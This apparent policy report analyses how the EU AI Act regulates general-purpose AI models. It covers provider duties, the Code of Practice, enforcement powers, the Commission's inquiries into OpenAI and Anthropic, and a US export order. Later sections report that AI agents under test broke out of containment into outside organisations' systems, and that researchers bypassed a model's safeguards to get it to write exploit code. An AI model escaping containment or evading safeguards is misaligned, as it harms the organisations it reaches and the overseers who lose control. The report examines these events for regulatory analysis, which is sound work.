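Companies that adapt someone else's model rarely become providers. The guidelines suggest that they do so only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. But if a developer clearly excludes the EU, as Meta did with Llama 4, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider and takes on the duties that the developer avoided.

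The Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause serious, large-scale harm. It presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a hundred times the first threshold. The provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the AI Office can receive notice long before the model is released. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers just as risky.

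The research group Epoch AI tracked about 18 models above 10²⁵ operations in May 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The true number is probably higher, because developers often keep their compute figures secret. Training compute is also an imperfect measure of danger, since more efficient methods can produce a capable model with fewer operations. The Commission has been reviewing the threshold.

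### What providers must do

The table combines the duties listed in *Article 53*, from the European Commission's online edition of the Act, with those in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The last column applies only to open-source models without systemic risk.

| Duty | Which models | Open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on training and testing, and give it to regulators on request | All | Yes |
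| Tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do | All | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | All | No |
| Publish a summary of the training content | All | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | All from providers based outside the EU | Yes |
| Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Systemic risk | No |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Systemic risk | No |
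| Track, report and address serious incidents | Systemic risk | No |
| Protect the model against theft and attack | Systemic risk | No |

Most of the duties for ordinary models are paperwork. The required copyright policy is more demanding, because the provider must identify and respect website owners' requests not to use their work for training. A provider that ignored these requests during training could not easily correct the problem afterwards for Europe alone.

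The duties for systemic-risk models are short and general. They don't specify which dangerous capabilities to test for or how much risk is too much. The Act left these details to a code of practice, which gave companies a second chance to bargain over them.

### The Commission's powers, step by step

A company does not need the Commission's approval to launch a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) says that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act creates no licensing procedure and does not make a company wait for an evaluation. The Commission's powers are mainly for investigating and correcting providers.

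The European Commission's first power, under *Article 91* of the AI Act, is to demand the documents a provider has to keep and any further information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. A panel of independent scientists that advises the Commission can also ask the Commission to make a request. The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent.

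If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the board of national representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Without these powers, the Commission would have to rely on the company's own test results.

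The Commission can then use Article 93 of the AI Act to ask a provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it did with TikTok's advertising archive under the Digital Services Act.

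Article 93 allows requests for measures, and a provider that refuses one risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act, withholding information, giving misleading answers, refusing access to the model or refusing a requested measure. Before imposing a fine, it must show intent or negligence and hear the company. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

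The fine for refusing to withdraw a model can be smaller than the cost of withdrawing it, which weakens this exclusion power. A provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and an annual EU profit of €1 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million, so over one year it would make more money by continuing to sell. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but, unlike the Digital Markets Act, sets no rate for them.

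In practice, few large providers would want to keep selling a model that the regulator wanted off the market. The Commission could open another case, and banks, hospitals and cloud companies would hesitate to offer the model to their own customers. The AI Office also supervises many products that a company builds on its own model, so it could act against a chatbot as well as the model behind it.

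The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. By November 2026 the Commission had used one of its enforcement powers to question OpenAI and Anthropic.

### OpenAI's threat to leave

The companies began bargaining over these rules long before anyone could enforce them. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He objected that the draft might classify ChatGPT and the model behind it as high-risk, a category meant for uses such as hiring and medical devices. Two days later, after European politicians criticised the remark, he wrote that OpenAI had no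 plans to leave.

The threat was not very credible. ChatGPT had returned to Italy less than a month earlier, after OpenAI made nearly all the changes the Garante wanted. The company was also looking for customers worldwide, and leaving Europe would have given its competitors a large market.

OpenAI still got much of what it wanted. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had told EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems were not inherently high-risk, and the final Act created separate rules for general-purpose models. This owed more to member states than to Altman's remark. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead, to protect European developers such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Governments that vote on a law have more influence over it than a foreign company threatening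 to leave, particularly when they share some of the company's objections.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice turns the Act's general duties into specific steps. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with contributions from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). These stakeholders included model developers such as OpenAI, which describes its part in a July 2025 update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024).

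The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter covers practices such as web scraping. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. They must write a framework that explains how they will assess risks and decide which are acceptable, and give the AI Office a report on each new model. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

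Whether to require outside testing was one of the main disputes. Companies complained that the requirement went beyond the Act, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led part of the drafting, argued that they should not assess their own work. According to CSIS, the final version requires a provider to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the provider cannot find qualified experts. The second exception could apply often, since few people can test the most advanced models and many of them work for the companies that build them.

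Providers must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. The European Commission promised signatories a simpler way to show compliance and said it would focus enforcement on whether they follow the Code. It must also take their commitments into account when setting a fine. A provider that does not sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that such a provider may receive more requests for information.

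Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Google signed but complained that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

Euronews counted 26 companies among the first signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 in September 2026, plus xAI for the safety chapter. The organisations no longer listed were little known, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all remained. Meta was still missing, as were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content.

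The list shows that most leading Western developers preferred a predictable relationship with the Commission to a dispute over whether their own methods were good enough, but not how much they gave up. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's safety measures with the companies' existing practices, and CSIS reports that it found a lot of overlap. Signing is easier for a company that already follows, or says it follows, many of the Code's measures.

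Meta's refusal was also less drastic than withholding a product. The company still had to follow the Act if it placed a new model on the EU market, and it could still defend its own approach. Refusing let it avoid endorsing rules it disliked while it waited to see how strictly the Commission enforced them.

### The 2026 amendments

Pressure on other parts of the Act was more successful. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. A spokesperson said there would be none. Four months later the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

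National governments gave final approval to the amendments on 29 June 2026. The amendments delay the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes smaller changes, including the removal of industrial machinery from the Act's direct scope and clearer limits on the AI Office's authority over products built on a provider's own model. National authorities remain responsible for some of these products, including those that police forces, courts and banks use.

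The amendments also made parts of the law stricter. They banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or depictions of child sexual abuse. They also shortened the grace period for existing products to start marking AI-generated content, from six months to three.

The EU delayed the high-risk rules but did not move the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. This counts against the idea that the delay was mainly meant to please Washington, since the general-purpose rules mattered most to American AI laboratories. European manufacturers and banks had much to gain from a delay to the high-risk rules. American pressure may still have helped, but the missing standards and complaints from European industry are enough to explain the delay.

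### Two predictions from 2022

The postponement also makes it harder to judge early predictions of the Act's influence abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the Act to spread both de facto and de jure, and thought the de facto effect most likely among large American technology companies whose products the Act would classify as high-risk.

In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Alex Engler argued that the effect would be smaller. Engler agreed that manufacturers would probably apply the rules to AI in their products worldwide, because separate production lines are expensive. But Engler expected foreign companies and governments to help write the technical standards, so the EU would not set the rules alone.

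Engler thought the Act's effect outside the EU on AI in services would depend on how closely a system was tied to an international network. LinkedIn recommends jobs using data from users around the world, so changing its algorithms for Europe alone would be hard. A company that builds a separate hiring tool for each client could follow the Act in Germany and ignore it in Texas. Engler expected bans on particular uses to have little effect outside the EU.

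The two accounts therefore differ mainly in how much of the AI market they expect to resemble LinkedIn, and less in their reasoning. Neither can be tested properly until the high-risk rules apply.

The two analyses suggest different outcomes for the notice that tells users they are talking to a machine. Engler expected websites to show it everywhere because adding it is trivial. Under Siegmann and Anderljung's formula, the choice depends on whether the notice drives away users elsewhere, since limiting it to Europe also costs little. The EU has required the notice only since August 2026. Any test of the prediction in the United States would also have to account for a California law that has required similar notices from companion chatbots since January.

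Engler wrote before ChatGPT and did not discuss general-purpose models. But a large model is more like LinkedIn than like a custom hiring tool, because a developer normally trains one model and sells it everywhere. If the developer tests that model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the Commission, the results are just as relevant to a user in Canada. Safeguards added after training are easier to vary geographically, since a company can apply a filter or switch off a feature in one region. The Act could therefore lead to testing that is relevant worldwide without protecting users everywhere equally.

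### Companies that mention the Act

The broadest data on the Act's reach come from a 2026 analysis of 2,973 companies by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company. Of the companies that cited the Act in their governance disclosures, 47% were headquartered outside the EU. The foundation called this evidence of a Brussels effect, though not yet a broad one.

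The 47% is a share of a small group of companies. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those frameworks mentioned the Act. That leaves roughly 205 companies, of which about 96, or about 3% of the whole sample, were based outside the EU. The 47% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many companies in the sample were European. If most were not, European companies were much more likely to cite the Act.

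A foreign headquarters also doesn't mean that a company is following the Act by choice. Hajdari writes at the start of the article that nearly half the companies citing the law have no legal duty to follow it, but later explains that the Act binds foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU. An American software company with customers in France may cite the Act because it has to obey it there. American companies made up 35% of the foreign group, and many of them were technology and healthcare firms that did a lot of business in Europe.

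Citing a law is weak evidence of obeying it. A company may mention the Act to warn investors about the cost of compliance, to reassure customers, or because a consultant supplied the wording. In the same data, only 12.4% of companies required a person to review individual AI decisions, which shows how far policies can be from practice. Evidence of a de facto effect would be a company that changed how it builds or sells AI outside Europe only because of the Act.

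### Safety documents and American state laws

The safety documents of the leading developers come closer to this kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company's practices meet new legal requirements. It serves as both the framework that a California law requires and the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework under the EU Code. Anyone in the world can read it, and OpenAI did not write a separate European version.

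It is difficult to say which law deserves the credit, because the American state laws ask for much the same thing. California's has applied since January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents. The comparison by CSIS shows where the EU goes further:

| | EU Act and Code | California and New York |
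|---|---|---|
| Models covered by the strictest duties | Above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Above 10²⁶ operations, from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other serious crimes with little human involvement, loss of control |
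| Harm that counts | Includes a single death, serious damage to infrastructure or the environment, and violations of rights | Catastrophic risks, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage |

The differences make it possible to trace some of the EU's influence. OpenAI's document covers the same four kinds of risk that the Code requires every signatory to assess, including harmful manipulation. The state laws don't require developers to assess manipulation. OpenAI had listed persuasion among the main risks in its Preparedness Framework in 2023, but voluntarily removed it in April 2025. The regulation is the most likely reason that OpenAI included a similar risk a year later in a document written for regulators.

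Evidence from other companies offers some support for this. When Anthropic announced its framework for the California law in December 2025, it listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its worldwide safety framework in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared. Google presented the addition as a result of its own research, which may also be true.

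California is at least as responsible as the EU for developers publishing their frameworks. The Code asks for a public summary only where it would help to assess or reduce risks, whereas California requires large developers to publish the framework itself. The EU probably adds more pressure to follow the framework, because the Commission could fine a company with Anthropic's 2025 revenue up to about $138 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

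Much of what both laws require predates them. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, and OpenAI writes that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, describes how the company has strengthened its practices in line with the EU's rules. OpenAI had an obvious reason to sound cooperative that week. Stronger evidence of the EU's influence would be a company postponing a launch or altering a model because of a risk that only the EU required it to assess. No such case was publicly known by early December 2026.

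CSIS doubts that the state laws themselves are a de jure Brussels effect. It argues that the European and American rules evolved together, because the same researchers, campaigners and companies worked on both. Bengio supported an earlier California bill and then helped lead the drafting of the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on the Code and on the report that shaped California's law. Training compute became influential as a threshold through an order that President Biden signed in October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its rules for general-purpose models.

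This is convincing about where the ideas came from, but it does not rule out European influence. People who had spent a year working on the Code could bring its solutions to Sacramento, and a company already preparing to follow the Code had less reason to oppose similar duties at home. The state laws are not simply weaker copies, since Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028 and the EU Act does not.

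South Korea is a clearer example of another government adopting the Act's approach. Its AI law, which took effect in January 2026, has special duties for "high-impact" uses and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But it uses Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the most advanced models, and its maximum fine is only about $20,000, so the law puts much less pressure on large companies than the Act does.

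### Could wider influence do harm?

Some legal scholars expect the Act's approach to spread and worry about the consequences. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act largely on its power to regulate the single market and modelled it on product safety law. That model works well for products such as lifts and toys, because an engineer can estimate how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. It works less well for discrimination or the gradual loss of privacy, which are hard to express as probability multiplied by severity. Many small harms may also add up to a large one without any single product seeming dangerous.

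Most other governments do not have the EU's legal limits and could protect these rights directly. If they copy the Act because they lack the experts to write their own law, they also copy its gaps. Companies and the public may then assume that any product meeting the European standard is safe in every respect. Private standards bodies would have considerable influence over what rights mean in practice, although few citizens can follow or join their discussions. If the EU persuades other countries to write the same approach into treaties, it could also make its own law harder to improve.

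The argument usefully corrects the assumption that a strict rule does more good the further it spreads, but the effect on a country depends on what it would otherwise have done. A government that would have passed a strong law on rights may lose something by copying Brussels, while one that would have passed nothing probably gains. The concern applies more to hiring tools and credit scoring than to tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, which resemble ordinary safety engineering. The EU's rules for hiring and credit scoring will not apply until December 2027, so other governments can still see how they work before deciding whether to copy them.

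## The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into outside organisations' computer systems. Both companies had disclosed this by the end of July, days before the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. The incidents led to the first known use of those powers against named developers. This is an unusual case of market access leverage because the Commission is asking what the companies did inside their own laboratories, while earlier cases mostly concerned products and services Europeans were already using.

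### From voluntary documents to formal requests

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A company can choose what to include in a voluntary document, but it can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request.

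It is not entirely clear when the two companies received their first requests. On 9 September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) described the Commission's questions to selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. The Commission later confirmed that it had written to more than 30 AI companies but did not name them. According to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic in an October interview and said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) dates the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic to October, so the two companies may have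 been among those the Commission initially left out.

In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Five days earlier, she had told the Act's scientific panel that the security questions included whether developers ran models in environments the models could not escape.

The Commission asked for more details in November. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, lists three questions to which the panel had contributed. The Commission wanted to know about all instances in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The first question goes well beyond the incidents that had made the news. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk,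 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. Stanciuc adds that neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg. Their replies to the Commission are not public. Opening an investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

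### Does the Act cover testing?

Lawyers quickly questioned whether the Commission had any case, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption has two parts, and one helps the companies more than the other.

Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. This should help a university more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which develop models mainly to sell them. Article 2(8) is broader, exempting research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market, whatever the developer plans to do with it later.

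The exception in Article 2(8) for "testing in real world conditions" probably does not apply, even when an agent has reached a real organisation's systems. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and the companies had not intended their agents to break into anything.

The lawyers' reading also fits the Act's design, which follows product safety law. A toy regulator, for example, checks toys on sale but not the manufacturer's prototypes.

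The opposing view is that a company already selling leading models in Europe has duties throughout a model's life. Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess and reduce risks that may come from the model's development, as well as its sale or use. The Act's preamble refers to measures along the "entire model's lifecycle". Under the Commission's guidelines, that lifecycle begins with the main training run, and versions the provider later develops from it count as the same model. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Code of Practice, whose safety chapter covers the same period. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

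Both readings have a weakness. If the exemption covers everything that happens before a sale, it is hard to see why Article 55 mentions development. The companies could answer that the article refers to dangers that arise during training and cause harm after release. If the lifecycle duties cover every test, the exemption means very little for any company with a leading model on sale, although the lawmakers expressly included models in it.

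A middle position seems easier to defend, in which the exemption would protect the test but not the later decision to sell. A company that places a model on the EU market must have assessed its risks, and an escape during testing is relevant to that assessment. The Commission could therefore examine what the company learned and what it did about it, even if it couldn't punish the company for the escape.

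Whether the exemption applies also depends largely on which model was being tested. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved was the company's flagship, Sol. If Europeans could already use Sol at the time, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it was testing a model it had not yet placed on the market. It would have a much stronger case for exempting an unreleased prototype, even one used in the same test.

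The Commission also faces a difficulty with Article 55, which concerns systemic risks "at Union level", so it matters whether the incidents affected anyone in the EU. One of the organisations was Hugging Face, a New York-based platform for sharing AI models, founded by French entrepreneurs. An open letter in November stated that AI systems had attacked European IT systems, but the Commission was still asking the companies about this that month.

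The other difficulty is that the companies disclosed the incidents before the Act's article on fines began to apply, so they could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case if their safety practices were still inadequate afterwards, or if their answers were incomplete.

No court has ruled on any of this. The two main readings would work out roughly as follows:

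| Model | If the exemption covers all testing before a sale | If duties last throughout a model's life |
|---|---|---|
| On sale in the EU and under further testing | Covered | Covered |
| Under test and later sold in the EU | Covered from the sale, when the Commission can ask about earlier risk assessment | Covered from the main training run |
| Used only inside the company, but essential to a service it sells in the EU | Probably covered once in use | Covered |
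| Used only for research inside the company | Not covered | Covered if it is a version of a model on sale; otherwise doubtful |
| Developed by a company that sells nothing in the EU | Not covered | Not covered |

### Models that never reach the market

The dispute matters most for models that a company uses internally and never sells. Under the narrow reading, a laboratory could use its most capable model for its own research for years without having to explain this to the Commission. The Act could even give the laboratory a reason to avoid releasing a risky model, since its duties would begin only at release. The Commission could threaten to obstruct a future sale, but this would give it little leverage over a company that has no plans to sell the model.

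Under the broad reading, the Commission could use the models a company sells as leverage over its internal models, because careless handling of an internal model could put the company's existing European business at risk. This would work on OpenAI and Anthropic, which have such business, but not on a laboratory that built models only for itself or for its own government.

The Commission would also struggle to justify in court removing a marketed model because of an accident with a different, unsold one. It would have to show a connection, for example that the company relied on the same inadequate risk assessment for both. A request to improve that assessment would be much easier to defend than a withdrawal.

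If a company did agree to contain its models better, people outside Europe would also benefit, because measures that stop a model from escaping onto computers in Europe would also stop it from escaping onto computers elsewhere. But as with any rule that a company cannot confine to Europe, the cost would also be worldwide, which gives the company more reason to resist.

The requests themselves have already extended the Commission's influence into testing. Either company could have refused to answer questions it considered outside the Act. Both replied, although the public does not know how fully. Answering took fairly little effort, while refusing could have led to a fine and a public dispute about safety, so the replies do not show that the companies accept the Commission's reading of the Act. The replies do give the AI Office information the companies had not volunteered.

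In her State of the Union speech in September, Commission President von der Leyen said the EU would bring AI laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*. Members of the European Parliament gave this a mixed response. Sceptics among them noted that most leading developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

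The sceptics' objection that the companies are based outside Europe is weak, since Apple, Meta and OpenAI all are and have all changed products to meet EU rules. Their case is stronger if the aim is to slow model development, which happens before a sale, when the research exemption is strongest and the EU has the least to withhold. Virkkunen has also taken the issue to the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, arguing that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to recur. This suggests that the Commission doesn't expect EU market access to be enough on its own.

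### The AI Office's capacity

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 staff. In June 2026 Virkkunen told Parliament that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no power to compel companies, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

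The AI Office can get help from a scientific panel. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists its 60 members, who include Anderljung, a co-author of the 2022 predictions about the Act's influence abroad, and Bengio. Most members have other jobs, usually at universities, so the panel cannot replace full-time investigators. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission, and the AI Office can hire outside experts to evaluate a model.

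Having a team of only 36 people is less of a problem here than it might be in other cases, because the companies have admitted that their agents got out and the AI Office does not have to discover or prove that. Judging whether their risk assessments and safeguards were adequate is still demanding, particularly if a company answers with thousands of pages of technical evidence. A larger weakness is that the office depends on the companies to report incidents that nobody else has noticed, since even a team ten times the size could not check every test at every laboratory.

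### Could the Commission remove a leading model?

In the November letter, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to support full enforcement. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary, they also asked the EU to develop the means to check companies' claims on matters such as computing power and test results. This ability would make full enforcement more realistic, since the Commission would need solid evidence to defend a removal in court.

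Virkkunen has been more cautious. In the October interview, she said that companies' warnings about their own models could be partly marketing, but that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That position leaves the decision to the company and is not a threat to remove a model that the company considers safe.

The Commission has never ordered a general-purpose model off the market. Its powers were only four months old in early December, so this is weak evidence that it never will. The record of the Digital Services Act is more discouraging, since no regulator has used its blocking power, even after Grok's images. If the AI inquiries take two years, as the first part of the case against X did, the models will probably be obsolete before there is a decision. A removal order would then matter only if it also covered their successors.

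Removing the models would also hurt European businesses. Many have built them into customer service, programming and office software, and the Commission acknowledges in a July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI that the most advanced capabilities come mainly from outside the EU. Some customers could switch to Google or Mistral within days, but a bank that had spent months testing and approving one model for sensitive work would need much longer. Removing both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would be far more disruptive than removing either company's alone, because customers of one could otherwise switch to the other. The US government would also be likely to retaliate.

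A long ban on a leading model over incidents that have already ended is not a very credible threat, but a short or partial restriction is more believable. The Commission could ask a company to switch off certain agent functions in Europe until it fixed a problem, or to withdraw one version while leaving an older one available. Italy's block on ChatGPT was similar in that OpenAI could return once it met a short list of conditions, though few businesses depended on the chatbot then.

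Even a threat that the Commission is unlikely to carry out can persuade a company to comply if complying costs little. Suppose the EU provides a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, which would have been about $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026. A 5% chance of losing six months of EU sales at that level would cost the company about $80 million in expected revenue. Anthropic should be willing to pay for better containment if that costs less, but it would probably risk losing the sales if the Commission demanded that it stop developing its next model.

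The possible fine is also growing, because a fine imposed in 2027 would depend on turnover in 2026. Anthropic's turnover in the first half of 2026 alone would raise its maximum fine from about $138 million to about $489 million. OpenAI's maximum was already around $390 million, based on its estimated 2025 revenue. A fine near these maximums is unlikely because of the doubts about the research exemption.

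If the Commission opens formal investigations, binding commitments are a more likely result than removal. The companies could promise stronger containment, outside tests and faster incident reports, and in return the Commission would close the cases without having to defend its reading of the exemption in court. Both sides have a reason to accept this, because the Commission risks a judgment that could put internal testing beyond its reach, and the companies risk one that would give the Commission a say in how they run their laboratories.

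## The American export order of June 2026 and models Europe cannot buy

The Commission can threaten to take a model off the European market only if the model is on sale there. In 2026 developers began offering their strongest cybersecurity models only to organisations they had chosen, few of them European. In June the American government barred foreigners for 18 days from using Anthropic's two newest models. In both cases Europeans were seeking access, and the Commission had little to withhold.

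### Models for chosen customers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than people can. Because criminals could use such a model to break into the systems that banks would use it to repair, Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations that would use it for defence. In early June The Next Web reported that about 40 vetted American companies and some government bodies had access, and that British financial institutions had recently got it. Two weeks later, Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that no European bank had access.

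The Commission met with Anthropic four or five times that spring but did not get access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it.

OpenAI was quicker to offer the Commission access. It announced a limited preview of a rival model on 7 May in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), and made the offer within days. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote that the company was also contacting national governments. According to PYMNTS, the offer extended to European businesses and cyber authorities, but only for vetted security teams.

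GPT-5.5 gave Europeans a partial substitute for Mythos. TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* reports that Britain's institute found the two models performed about equally well on cyber tasks. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to offer Europeans access, since it could impress their governments while its main competitor was refusing them.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its AI Act powers began in August. This was a weak threat, because Anthropic was not selling Mythos in the EU. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, was more careful, telling the European Parliament that Anthropic would come under the office's jurisdiction in order to operate in the EU. Anthropic did sell other models to Europeans, so it had some reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

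Thirty members of the European Parliament also applied political pressure, writing to Virkkunen in May to ask for access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Commission officials then planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access in person, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

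Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed by 1 June to let ENISA join Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep its access secure, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. This was reasonable to negotiate because anyone who broke into ENISA's account would have a very good tool for breaking into other systems. They were still negotiating when the American government intervened.

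### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

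| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Customers worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposed the licence requirement | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | The department exempted a list of "trusted partners" | No customers | More than 100 American organisations |
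| 1 July | Anthropic restored access, a day after the department lifted the controls | Customers worldwide | American organisations on the list |
| 10 September | The Commission confirmed that ENISA had access | Customers worldwide | ENISA as well |

The exemption of 26 June also covered the partners' foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A German engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5, while Germany's cybersecurity agency could not.

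The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also said in an open letter that the threat was overstated.

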